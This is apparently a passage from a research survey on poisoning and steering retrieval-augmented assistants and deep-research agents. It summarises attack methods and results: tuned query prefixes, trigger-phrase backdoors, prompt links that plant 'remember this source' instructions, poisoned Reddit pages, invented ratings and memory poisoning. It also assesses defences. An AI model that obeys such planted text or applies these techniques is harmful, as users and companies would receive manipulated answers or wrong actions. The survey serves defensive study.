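The comparison also measured sentiment, meaning whether the wording sounds positive or negative, but sentiment is a poor substitute for stance. If the question is whether a town should ban fireworks, an answer that describes burned children and terrified dogs sounds negative but supports the ban. A calm list of legal objections to the ban may sound neutral and still oppose it.

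The test would therefore miss an attack that changed the stance of many answers without making them sound negative. The measure also favored Confundo, because Hu and colleagues had trained it with a reward for producing the desired sentiment. They used a different classifier for the final scores than for training, but both measure tone. The gap between 10% and 60% is good evidence that Confundo makes answers sound more negative, but much weaker evidence of how far each attack changes their stance.

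The low figure for the earlier attacks is still a reason to be cautious about their original results. The effect seems to depend heavily on the set-up, given that figure and the small shifts under newer retrievers. None of these opinion tests used a leading commercial model from 2026, so they don't show how large the effect would be in the assistants most people use now.

### Did readers change their minds?

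Chen and colleagues divided 54 people into two equal groups. One group used an unaltered question-answering system and the other used a manipulated one, and both then gave their opinions on a seven-point scale. The Topic-FlipRAG study did the same with 54 students. The table converts all the results to a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

| Study | Topic | Attacker's side | Unaltered system | Manipulated system |
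|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlippedRAG | Genetically modified organisms | For | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| FlippedRAG | Corporate income tax | Against | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| FlippedRAG | Medical aid in dying | Against | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Topic-FlipRAG | Becoming vegetarian | For | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Topic-FlipRAG | Colonising space | Against | 0.76 | 0.59 |

All five differences are in the direction the attacker intended, which is hard to dismiss as chance. Their size is much less certain, because both studies compared opinions only after people had used the systems. With 27 people per group, some of the difference could have existed beforehand.

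The DiscourseFlip study improved on this by asking participants for their opinions before and after they used the system. It had 81 students in three groups, and its topics were Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James. Opinions stayed largely stable among those who used the unaltered system. In the group that used the manipulated one, 52% moved toward the attacker's side after four rounds of questions per topic, and the paper reports average shifts of 23% and 24%. Those averages may cover only the people who moved. If they include everyone in the group, those who moved must have shifted by more than 40% of the scale on average, which seems a lot for such a short session.

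The remaining 27 students looked for signs of manipulation in the same altered answers. Gong and colleagues report that over 85% of the students' judgments either found nothing wrong or named the wrong target, and conclude that the attack is well hidden. But 20 of the 27 suspected manipulation in the answers about Biden, and 13 did in the answers about James. Most of them misidentified what the attacker was promoting or attacking. Nobody checked unaltered answers for manipulation, so it isn't clear how many of these suspicions came from being asked to look.

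All three studies measured opinions around a single session in which the assistant supplied the information, so they don't show whether changes in opinion last. People who also consult other sources may be harder to persuade.

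## Can the wording of a query steer what is retrieved?

A question that favours one side can produce a one-sided answer even from a balanced corpus. In a system that ranks by similarity, any change to the query moves its embedding and may change the top-k results. Cases of steering through wording differ in who chooses the words and who is misled.

| What steers retrieval | Who words the query | Who is misled |
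|---|---|---|
| A slanted question | The user | The user |
| Words added to a question | Anyone able to alter the query, including the user | The user, or the company running the system |
| A trigger phrase | The user, in an ordinary question | The user |
| A pre-filled prompt | Whoever made the link | The person who clicks it |

Of these, only the trigger phrase also requires planted documents.

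### Slanted questions

A slanted question favours passages that share its premise because its embedding is closer to theirs. In a simplified embedding of two numbers, the first could represent the subject and the second the side a text takes. A passage on the benefits of coffee is (0.8, 0.6), and one on its harms is (0.8, −0.6). A neutral question, (1, 0), has a similarity of 0.80 to both. A question about why coffee is dangerous, (0.96, −0.28), has a similarity of 0.94 to the passage on harms and 0.60 to the passage on benefits.

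Real embedding models probably separate the two sides much less clearly, since they distinguish contradictory facts poorly. But their scores are also close together, so a small bias toward one side can still determine which passages reach the top five.

The best evidence on how people are affected comes from ordinary web search. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They first asked 768 people what they believed about six topics and what search term they would use to learn more. They then randomly assigned 1,658 other people to search Google with one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". The last column gives the resulting gap in beliefs as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

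| Topic | Share of people's own search terms that were slanted | Effect of opposite terms on beliefs (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 1.08 |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.54 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.29 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 1.39 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.50 |
| Bitcoin | 13% | 0.69 |

The search results themselves seem to have caused the gap. When Leung and Urminsky showed 251 people the same balanced results but told them the results came from different caffeine searches, their beliefs didn't differ.

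These effects are large, but they come from assigning everyone a slanted term, and most people don't choose one themselves. The slant also correlated only weakly with people's earlier beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). A study of 751 people gives a better idea of the everyday effect. Half searched for caffeine in their own words, and half used a term covering both benefits and risks. A one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards among people who used their own words, and a 0.55-point difference among those given the balanced term. Slanted searching therefore helped people keep their existing beliefs, but most of that persistence remained with the balanced term.

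Few people deliberately word a search to confirm what they believe. When participants chose a food whose health effects they were unsure about and searched for those effects, only 8% said they had done this.

People may slant their questions more in a conversation than in a search box. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 people to research a controversial topic using either a conventional search page or a RAG assistant built on GPT-4. Both searched the same 47 documents per topic (18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral). On average, the share of a person's queries that agreed with their prior view exceeded the share that went against it by 1.5 percentage points for web search and 15 to 16 points for the assistant. At about three and a half queries each, the gap for assistant users amounts to roughly one extra belief-confirming query for every two people.

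The extra slant did little immediate harm. Attitudes barely moved in any group, and the essays participants wrote afterwards were equally one-sided whichever system they had used. But the assistant's users showed a larger gap in how much they agreed with two new articles, one on each side (about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8). In a second experiment, with 213 people, Sharma and colleagues found that an assistant biased toward the user's own view made the slanted questioning worse, so slanted answers could encourage more slanted questions.

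Wording also affects how the language model uses the passages it receives. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), answers to health questions were most often right when the question assumed something true, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it assumed something false. This order held across models and datasets. Leung and Urminsky likewise found gaps of about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy when people read answers from GPT-3.5, which weren't based on a Google search. To separate this effect from retrieval, *FramingQA* (2026) keeps the supporting text fixed and changes only the question. A balanced top five therefore doesn't guarantee a balanced answer.

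### Words added to a question

Someone who can add words to a query can move its embedding much further than a natural slant would. Some models compute an embedding by averaging the internal vectors **h**ᵢ for the L tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text:

$$\mathbf{e}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{h}_i$$

Every added token pulls on this average. In the earlier example from the shop, the returns policy lay at 0°, the warranty terms at 60° and a question about returns at 10°. If the question has ten tokens and someone adds five that point at 60°, the average moves to about 26°, which is still closer to the policy. If the five tokens point at 100° instead, the average moves to about 37°, and the warranty terms rank first. The added words don't need to resemble the target passage, as long as they pull hard enough in its direction. (This treats the tokens as independent and equally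 strong. In a real model, added words also change the vectors of the words around them.)

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models*, searched for short prefixes that, when added to a query, would replace the correct passage in the results with a chosen wrong one. The search requires access to the embedding model and both passages, but not to the rest of the corpus. They used four collections of 1,000 entries, about people in film, basketball players, books and Nobel laureates. The ranges below cover all four collections.

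| Embedding model | Correct passage in top 10, original question | Chosen wrong passage in top 10, with prefix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 52–82% | 60–89% |
| Mistral-7B | 82–94% | 30–59% |
| Qwen-7B | 72–80% | 46–65% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 97–100% | 20–72% |

The first three models are general language models used as retrievers, and GPT-J missed the correct passage for almost half of the film questions even without the prefix. The last row is the most informative because that model was built for retrieval and performed almost perfectly until the prefix was added. The study shows that the attack is possible, but its rates are weak evidence about current systems because all four models date from 2021 to 2024 and the passages came from templates that made them unusually alike.

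Hu and colleagues also trained a small classifier to detect the prefixes from the model's internal activity, and it detected 79 to 99% of them. But the prefixes weren't designed to evade the classifier, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle an adaptive attack. It also doesn't show how often the classifier would flag ordinary questions, because the comparison group contained only questions with harmless prefixes.

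To mislead another user, an attacker still has to get the words into that user's query. A browser extension could insert them, or a website could offer them in a "useful prompt" to copy. A customer could also try to mislead a company by adding the words to her own question, hoping its assistant will promise a refund that the policy doesn't allow.

### Trigger phrases

In a trigger attack, the attacker plants a passage that the retriever returns only when a query contains a particular name or phrase. A user triggers the attack by asking an ordinary question that happens to contain that name or phrase.

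If a phrase shifts a question's embedding from **q** to roughly **q** + **δ**, the planted passage **p** gets this dot-product score:

$$(\mathbf{q}+\boldsymbol{\delta})\cdot\mathbf{p}=\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}+\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{p}$$

The attacker wants a passage to score low on most questions but much higher when the query contains a particular phrase. If a passage needs a score of 0.80 to reach the top-k, one that scores 0.50 on most questions is not retrieved, but a phrase that adds 0.35 raises its score to 0.85 and brings it into the results.

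Xue, Zheng and colleagues (*BadRAG*, 2024) used this approach with groups of related triggers, such as words associated with a political party. They assumed a white-box attacker and tuned each passage to be close to questions with a trigger and far from questions without one. Ten planted passages appeared in the results for 98.2% of triggered questions. GPT-4's refusal rate on the targeted questions rose from 0.01% to 74.6%, and in a separate attack the rate of negative answers rose from 0.22% to 72%. The ten passages made up 0.04% of the corpus, which implies a corpus of about 25,000 passages, roughly a hundredth the size of the one in the main PoisonedRAG test.

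*Phantom* (2024) describes an attack that needs only one planted passage. The attacker's aims can include making the model behave harmfully or use its tools.

In the benchmark of 13 attacks, BadRAG and Phantom were much weaker when the retriever used cosine similarity instead of the dot product, so an attack that works against one retriever may not work against another.

An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal a trigger attack. If the trigger appears in one question in a thousand, a random test of 500 questions has about a 39% chance of including it. Even then, one bad answer would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. A more useful test is to add names to ordinary questions, one at a time, and check whether any name causes the same passage to be retrieved regardless of the question. The names of the company's products, its rivals and well-known politicians are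 sensible ones to try first, though nobody can test every possible phrase.

### Links that supply the query

Many AI assistants accept links that fill in a prompt, so a website can write the query for its visitors. Microsoft (2026) found companies using such links to promote themselves, often behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Along with the request for a summary, the prompts contained instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

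Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 real companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. Free tools for making the links were already available as a marketing aid.

These are counts of attempts. Microsoft reports that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviour. The counts also can't show how common the practice is, because they leave out links that never appeared in an email and don't include the total number of links examined.

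The prompts targeted the assistant's memory, but the same kind of link could carry a slanted question or a tuned prefix. Such a link would be harder to detect. Microsoft advises security teams to search links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source", which would not appear in a question about why a rival's product is dangerous.

### Rewriting the query

A system can replace the user's wording with a neutral version before it searches. Leung and Urminsky saw Microsoft's Bing do this with some slanted queries when its AI search was new. For example, it changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons". But in a test with 296 people, opposite questions about caffeine still led to different beliefs.

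Rewriting a query usually requires an extra call to a language model, which delays every search. It can also discard what the user wanted. A pharmacist who asks why two drugs are dangerous together needs the dangers, but a search for pros and cons would give half the space to other material. If the shop's assistant shortens "Can I return a laptop I've opened?" to "laptop returns policy", it may miss the exception for opened boxes. Giving the language model the original question alongside the retrieved passages limits this loss, but also lets the question's slant influence the answer.

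Rewriting the query may well remove a meaningless prefix, but it is much less likely to remove a trigger, because the trigger is often the subject of the question. Rewriting also does little against passages planted for one question, as the small effect of rewording in the benchmark showed.

### Searching more than once

Another option is to search with several phrasings, including opposed ones, and merge the results. In one of Leung and Urminsky's experiments, 770 people searched for how age affects thinking. Those shown combined results from both sides viewed ageing minds more positively, on average, than those shown results only for their own search term (3.88 compared with 3.28). In another study, of 193 people, results for the user's own caffeine search were alternated with results for a balanced one, and average beliefs rose from 4.22 to 4.72. People in both studies found the broader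 results no less useful or relevant.

Both studies show that merged results change beliefs, but neither shows that they make beliefs more accurate. On a question with a settled answer, such as where Barack Obama was born, the opposing search may bring in misinformation, as Leung and Urminsky acknowledge. They also note that broader results may only confuse someone who wants a simple fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's opening hours.

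The extra searches take fairly little compute, but space in the prompt is limited. If two searches take turns filling ten places, the user's own wording supplies only five passages, so a passage that ranked seventh for the original question is left out unless the other search also finds it. The system could retrieve more passages, but that would make the prompt longer. Merging the results by highest overall score could let one phrasing fill every place, while preferring passages that appear in several lists would favour bland overviews that match everything.

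An option that takes less compute is to leave the search unchanged and tell the model to weigh both sides. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) includes such an instruction, which adds no model call. In a study of 793 people, Leung and Urminsky found that asking a chatbot for a balanced answer shifted its users' beliefs. But the instruction can't restore an objection that the retriever left out, unless the model can supply it without retrieval.

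### Showing the query

An assistant can also display the query it ran. This takes almost no computation and lets people correct a bad rewrite. The customer with the opened laptop would see that "opened" was missing and could put it back.

Displaying the query is probably a weaker remedy for slant, because people often don't notice their own. In a study of 130 people, making a second search didn't weaken the link between earlier and final beliefs. Asking people, before they searched, how the opposite term might have changed their beliefs did help. In a study of 431 people, that question cut the gap between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks from 1.67 points to 0.87. A displayed query is a much weaker hint than that question.

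Making a pre-filled prompt visible doesn't reliably stop it either. In Microsoft's demonstration, the full text appeared in both the link's address and the assistant's input box, but a hurried user could easily overlook it. People would have a better chance to notice if the assistant waited for confirmation before running a prompt from a link, though this would add a click.

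## What changes when an agent searches in many steps and keeps a memory?

An agent that searches in several steps writes most of its own queries, usually after reading the results of the previous search. A misleading passage can therefore change both what the agent searches for next and what it answers.

Suppose the customer returns her laptop and asks an agent to choose and order another. The agent makes a plan, perhaps to compare prices, battery life and repair costs. It sends a query for each part, reads some of the results, takes notes and decides what to look up next. After a few rounds it recommends a laptop or places the order. It may also save notes for later sessions, such as "prefers light laptops" or "this shop is reliable". *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen et al., 2026) estimates that agents built to write long research reports run tens to hundreds of searches per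 question, while ordinary RAG runs one.

Errors can spread in new ways in this loop. A page the agent reads early can shape its later queries, and a mistake saved in its notes can resurface a month later. The agent can also act on a false claim before anyone has read it.

### How an agent's queries drift

An agent's queries can drift off topic without an attacker, even when each query follows sensibly from the page before it. For example, a page on battery life might mention swollen batteries, so the agent searches for battery safety. That search returns an airline's rules on lithium batteries, and soon the agent is reading about hand luggage.

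If each new query's embedding turns 15° from the previous one, always in the same direction, the cosine similarity between neighbouring queries stays at 0.97, but after four rewrites the similarity to the original question has fallen to 0.50. A drift check therefore has to compare each query with the original question rather than with the previous query.

Even that comparison is a weak test. Luo and colleagues found that in ordinary runs of a research agent, follow-up queries had a median similarity of 0.60 to the original question. When planted pages drew the agent toward an invented product rating, the queries that named the rating had a median of 0.42. But the two groups overlapped so much that a cut-off that removed 9% of the ordinary queries removed only 39% of the misdirected ones. An agent doing good research also moves away from the original wording when it follows an unexpected lead.

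### Many questions, the same few pages

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that agents often lack the protection that might seem to come from unpredictable queries, which an attacker can't match a page to in advance. They tested three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, with 176 questions on 11 subjects, such as cancelling an internet contract and choosing a dating app.

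Eight platforms where users write the content supplied 17 to 23% of the pages retrieved, and Reddit supplied 54 to 71% of those. Wikipedia, which the paper often mentions alongside Reddit, supplied far fewer. It was in a group of five platforms that together supplied under 9%.

To find the pages most useful to an attacker, Zhang and colleagues calculated how often each page u recurs across a set of related questions Q:

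$$\rho_A(u;Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbb{1}\left[u\in R_A(q)\right]$$

Here R_A(q) is the set of pages that agent A retrieves for question q. If the agent retrieves one Reddit thread for 12 of 16 questions, the thread's recurrence is 0.75. Recurrence gets high because differently worded queries go to the same search engine, and one popular thread about cancelling a contract can match most of them. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions that compared products. By contrast, questions about weight-loss supplements produced at most one recurring user-written page per agent.

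Editing real threads would have misled people, so the researchers wrote a program that sits between the agent and the search service. The program added false text to the agent's copy of a targeted page only when a search returned that page, and it left the live page unchanged. The added text promoted something fictional, such as a Mexican restaurant near Austin, so a report that named it could only have got the name from the planted text.

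In one test, the program added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, with three target pages per subject.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted share of the retrieved text (median) | 0.6% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Runs that received planted text | 36% | 76% | 62% |
| Reports naming the fictional item, among those runs | 53% | 41% | 30% |
| Reports naming the fictional item, among all runs | 19% | 31% | 18% |

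According to the detailed results, the paper's headline figures of 30 to 53% in the third row are mention rates with three poisoned pages, counting only runs that received the planted text. The abstract instead describes them as citation rates from poisoning a whole subreddit (a Reddit community). The last row's rates of 18 to 31% are a better guide to the overall risk, and they are still high for text that made up less than 4% of what the agent retrieved.

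Search engines also return short snippets, and some agents read only those. Adding about 13 words to one page's snippet put the fictional item in 22 to 37% of all reports. The rate varied widely by subject. Among runs that received the text, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45 to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0 to 30%.

These tests favoured the attacker in some ways. Zhang and colleagues chose subjects where user-written pages were likely to appear, and picked their targets from the agents' own search records. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and no moderator could delete the planted text. But the researchers put the text at the end of each page, where an agent is most likely to cut it off.

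A broader test on 460 questions about medical supplements gave a lower rate. The planted text reached Co-STORM in 21.5% of runs, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

The researchers counted commercial agents' citations instead of attacking the agents, because an attack would have required poisoning live pages. User-written pages made up 12% of citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (3 of 748) from OpenAI's equivalent. Agents that use the same web can evidently differ a lot in their exposure.

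Blocking user-written pages stops this attack, although an attacker could still edit pages on sites missing from the blocklist. Zhang and colleagues say that blocking also makes reports worse, but they measured only a small loss. When they blocked the eight platforms in Co-STORM, the average number of pages retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and a language model's rating of the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They suspect that the rating doesn't capture the value of first-hand experience. That is plausible for a question about brunch or a faulty router, where other customers' accounts may be more useful than any official page. A company whose questions rarely need such experience could probably block these sites without making its reports much worse.

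### Planting a line of inquiry

An attacker who gets the agent to read a page early can also influence the rest of its research. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted documents in the search results of gpt-researcher, an open-source agent. One set argued that mainstream nuclear fusion had failed and that a fringe alternative, sonofusion, had overtaken it. After reading these documents, the agent added a separate research task on sonofusion, and its searches for that task matched more of the planted documents.

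Pan and colleagues tested whether the agent's plan or the number of planted documents did more damage. They saved the agent's task lists from runs with one planted document and from runs with five, then repeated the searches for each list with either one or five planted documents. They scored each report by the weighted share of its claims that matched the planted ones, giving a plain factual claim a weight of 4 and a claim that frames the whole subject 8.

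| Source of the task list | 1 planted document during the searches | 5 planted documents during the searches |
|---|---|---|
| Run with 1 planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Run with 5 planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the milder task list, the four extra documents made no difference, probably because the list's queries seldom retrieved them. Changing the list raised the score by 8.7 points even with a single planted document. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and the test covered only 25 questions. The condition in the bottom-right cell also appears in the main experiment, it seems, with a score of 26.4%, so gaps of two or three points mean little.

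*KidnapRAG* (2026) describes a way to lead the agent off the subject altogether. The attacker plants a document that seems relevant to the agent's current query but suggests a follow-up query on an obscure topic, where only the attacker's documents match. Those documents then suggest the next queries. They rank well without tuning because they have no competition, and the attacker can reuse them for unrelated questions.

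Luo and colleagues tried a subtler method that they call agenda seeding. They invented five models for each of 20 kinds of product and wrote reviews that made one model clearly the best. The attacker then planted three pages to promote the third-ranked model. One was a buying guide that agreed with the honest reviews but said that most reviewers overlook an important rating, such as a "Transient Load Stability Index" for portable power stations. The rating was fictional, and the guide didn't mention the attacker's product. The other two pages reported that this product scored best on the rating.

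The table shows how often the agent made the attacker's product its top pick. Each figure comes from 100 runs across three language models.

| Planted pages | Products with 18 honest pages | Products with 6 honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Three pages calling the product the best | 0% | 6% |
| The same pages, each with an instruction to the agent | 5% | 1% |
| Three pages built around an invented rating | 16% | 28% |

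The agent read the promotional pages in every run, but honest reviews contradicted them. No honest review mentioned the invented rating, so none contradicted it. This limits any defence that looks for disagreement between sources.

The models differed widely. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned the rating in all its reports but chose the attacker's product in only 2.5% of runs on well-covered products and 7.5% of runs on the others. For Qwen3.8-Flash, the rates were 22.5% and 47.5%. The products were fictional, so the models had no prior knowledge of them, and the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning. A customer using a stronger setup to compare well-known laptops would probably be harder to mislead.

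Keeping the agent close to the original question gave mixed results. Pan and colleagues repeated the question in the agent's instructions whenever it planned new searches, which cut their contamination score from 38.5% to 18.3% on ten questions. Luo and colleagues instead discarded follow-up queries whose embeddings were too far from the question. Fewer runs searched for the invented rating, but the attacker's product still came top in 20% of runs, the same as without the filter. The methods differ, so the filter's failure doesn't show that repeating the question would fail too. An attack can succeed without a follow-up search for the rating, since the pages about it often appeared in the first round of searches.

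### Does more searching correct an error?

More searching can correct an error if it brings in independent pages. Suppose the first search returns five pages, one of them false. Three more searches that each return five accurate pages reduce the false share from 1 in 5 to 1 in 20. But if one of those searches uses a term the attacker invented, and four of its five results are planted, the false share rises to 5 in 20, and the five false pages agree with each other and all have the same author.

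The best evidence for correction comes from Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*. They wrote 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, bias, advertising, harmful advice and prompt injection. In each case, they added one unreliable page to the real results of the agent's first search. They tested 17 language models in up to three kinds of agent.

The highest attack success rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in a system that searched once and then answered. The same model's rate fell to 77.8% when it could choose to search up to three times, and to 57.4% in an agent designed for longer research. The choice of model mattered more than the type of system, since attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only 4.6% of trials when it could choose its own searches.

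Dong and colleagues kept only cases in which the unreliable page had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, so these rates don't estimate how often search agents fail in ordinary use. The rates also combine all five risks, so they aren't comparable with the rates for false answers in PoisonedRAG.

A further experiment with GPT-4.1-mini separated the number of searches from the design of the agent.

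| How the agent searched | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, free to stop early | 75% | 74% | 74% |
| Simple agent, required to use them all | 50% | 44% | 37% |
| Research agent, free to stop early | 63% | 58% | 57% |
| Research agent, required to use them all | 59% | 56% | 46% |

Allowing the simple agent to search more did not help, as it tended to stop after too few searches. Forcing it to continue cut the attack's success rate from 50% to 37%. But the test's design favoured this result, because the unreliable page could appear only in the first search and every later search returned ordinary pages. According to Luo and colleagues' survey, an attack called Breadcrumbing is much more effective when the attacker can add a page to the results of every search.

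Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested agents against planted pages that could turn up at any stage. Their benchmark, HAE-GEO, has a clean copy of 72,039 web pages and three poisoned copies that each add 770 pages promoting invented brands. The planted pages make the same claims in all three poisoned copies and differ only in presentation, so any difference in results among the three should come from how convincing the pages look.

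The table shows how often an agent that had seen an invented brand went on to recommend it. The last row averages the ten models in the study.

| Model | Bare claim | Claim inside a guide or review | Claim with apparent supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33% | 48% | 47% |
| Kimi-K3 | 38% | 32% | 36% |
| Average of ten | 43% | 48% | 51% |

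These are 2026 models, so the problem has persisted as models have improved. Fake ratings, certificates and test reports made the planted claims more effective on average, though not for every model.

Searching in several steps still helped when Bi and colleagues compared it with a single search followed by a forced answer, using Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. Both models recommended fewer invented brands when they could keep searching, including on questions where they saw the planted claims under both conditions. Continued searching did not reliably make them better at recognising why the evidence was bad. An agent can avoid a fake brand just by finding a better-documented one.

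With ordinary instructions, agents sought and read independent evidence about a suspicious brand in only about 2% of runs. A prompt that warned them about poisoned pages raised this to 17% and cut the average rate of bad recommendations to between 29 and 39%, depending on the presentation. In 23 of the warned runs, the agent accepted the false claim and then found independent evidence, and in 17 of those it dropped the brand. The sample is very small, but it suggests that agents often correct themselves when they check and that they seldom check. The paper instead concludes that checking rarely leads an agent to correct itself.

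The two studies of planted research plans are less encouraging about longer searches. With three planted documents, Pan and colleagues' contamination score stayed between 13 and 16% whether the agent researched one level deep or four. In the deeper reports, the planted material appeared less as an obvious slant and more as plain statements of fact, which readers may find harder to spot. In Luo and colleagues' study, the attacker's product ranked first in 10 of 80 runs with three rounds of searching and 5 of 80 with one. That difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the extra rounds corrected the manipulation.

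These results suggest that the number of searches matters less than where the queries come from. A new search on the original question can find a page that contradicts the error, but a search for a term that only one website uses will mostly find pages that repeat the term. The agent shouldn't count those pages as independent support.

### Notes that return in later sessions

When the session ends, the agent loses the pages it read but may keep its notes on them. A note such as "this shop gives refunds for a year" often omits the claim's source, which might be an anonymous forum post. If the agent retrieves the note next month, it may treat the note as more reliable than the post. Deleting the post doesn't correct the note, and a note that was right when written can go out of date like any stored document.

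Memory poisoning has to meet the same two conditions as corpus poisoning, and attacks differ mainly in how the false record gets into the memory.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) relies on demanding conditions. The attacker must be able to write directly to the agent's memory or knowledge base, and needs an embedding model, ideally the one the agent uses, to tune a trigger phrase. That phrase must also appear in the instruction that the victim gives the agent. It moves the question into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space, next to the planted records. In tests on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent, the average success rate was above 80% with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned.

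In MINJA, a 2025 attack by Shen Dong and colleagues, an ordinary user corrupts an agent's memory by asking it questions, without write access to that memory. The questions lead the agent to save examples of faulty reasoning, for instance that a request about one patient calls for another patient's data. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these examples and follows them, even if the question contains no trigger phrase.

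MINJA depends on users sharing one memory. If each user's memory is kept separate, an attacker can poison only their own. In the original tests, more than 95% of attempts to store a record succeeded, and the attack then worked in over 70% of cases on most datasets.

Those figures came from conditions that favoured the attacker. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) repeated the attack on health-records agents and varied what the memory already held. The attack was far less effective when the memory held legitimate records, because of the same crowding effect. This effect probably protects a busy agent better than a new one, and common requests better than rare ones, for which the memory may hold no genuine example.

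Memory attacks also provide some of the clearest evidence that a false record can lead to a wrong action. The web experiments above measured what agents wrote, so a careful reader could still notice the mistake. But the driving agent in *AgentPoison* chose manoeuvres, and the health-records agents ran code to fetch patients' data. If the shop lets its assistant issue refunds, a false note about the returns period can cause it to issue a wrong refund before any employee sees an answer.

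## Has retrieval been manipulated in deployed products?

Most of the attacks described so far took place in systems that researchers had built or could control. In public products, journalists and researchers have repeatedly got false claims into chatbots' answers, and companies now sell articles written for AI assistants to retrieve. Political groups also publish such material, but researchers disagree about how much of it reaches chatbots' answers. Shoppers have lost money to fake shops that ChatGPT showed them, though nobody has established that the scammers manipulated retrieval to make the shops appear.

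### An invented hot-dog champion

In February 2026, BBC reporter Thomas Germain described in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* how he planted a false claim that he was a champion hot-dog eater. He published an article on his own website ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, based on an invented contest in South Dakota. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim to people who asked. Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that his site doesn't get much traffic.

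The cause is unusually clear because the claim existed nowhere else, but one false claim on a silly subject can't show how often such attempts succeed.

### A made-up concept on ten search tools

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a more systematic test in March and April 2026. They first asked ten AI search tools 120 questions and recorded which sites the tools cited. Six to ten of each tool's ten most-cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users.

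The researchers then used ordinary accounts to publish articles on nine such sites. The articles covered a fictional concept called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, a fictional keyboard, and whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained invented names or numbers that would be recognisable if a tool repeated them. The table shows the results for the first week, when the tools gave 1,004 answers, about 335 per topic.

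| Topic | Tools that cited a post | Answers that cited a post | Answers that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional concept | 8 of 10 | 129 | 66 |
| Fictional keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 | 4 |
| Opinion on programmers' jobs | 3 of 10 | 16 | 3 |

(The last column counts answers from the day each tool first cited a post on the topic.)

The eight tools that cited the concept included ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and "Google AI". Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* notes that the paper doesn't specify which Google product "Google AI" refers to.

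A citation shows that a post was retrieved, but not that its content reached the answer. Perplexity cited the concept posts in 13 of 35 answers but repeated no planted details, while Grok cited them in 30 of 32 and repeated details in 17. Counting repeated details could also miss some harm, because a tool might describe the concept as real without repeating any.

The method seems to work more often than the weak results for the keyboard and the opinion question suggest. In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues invented ten more topics, including products, places and foods, and published one post about each on three sites. For nine of the ten topics, at least one tool cited a post or repeated a planted detail. Across all 2,100 answers, 32% cited a post and 29% repeated a detail.

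### Why questions with few sources are the easiest targets

A data void is a topic on which searches find little or no reliable material. Germain's article filled one. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's data on searches for the article's topic showed a flat line.

A void makes both conditions for poisoning easier to meet. If the fifth-best genuine page on hot-dog contests for journalists has a similarity of only 0.45, almost any article on the subject will rank in the top five. The model's context then contains no competing answer, unlike in the benchmark where adding correct passages made PoisonedRAG much less successful.

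Whether there is a void depends on the question, so inventing a product doesn't guarantee one. No honest page discusses a fictional keyboard, but a person choosing a keyboard will retrieve plenty of reviews of real ones. This may explain why the fictional keyboard did worse than the fictional concept, since its test questions covered suitability, comparisons and whether to buy. Liu and colleagues can't confirm this, because the amount of competing material and the type of question both differed between the two cases.

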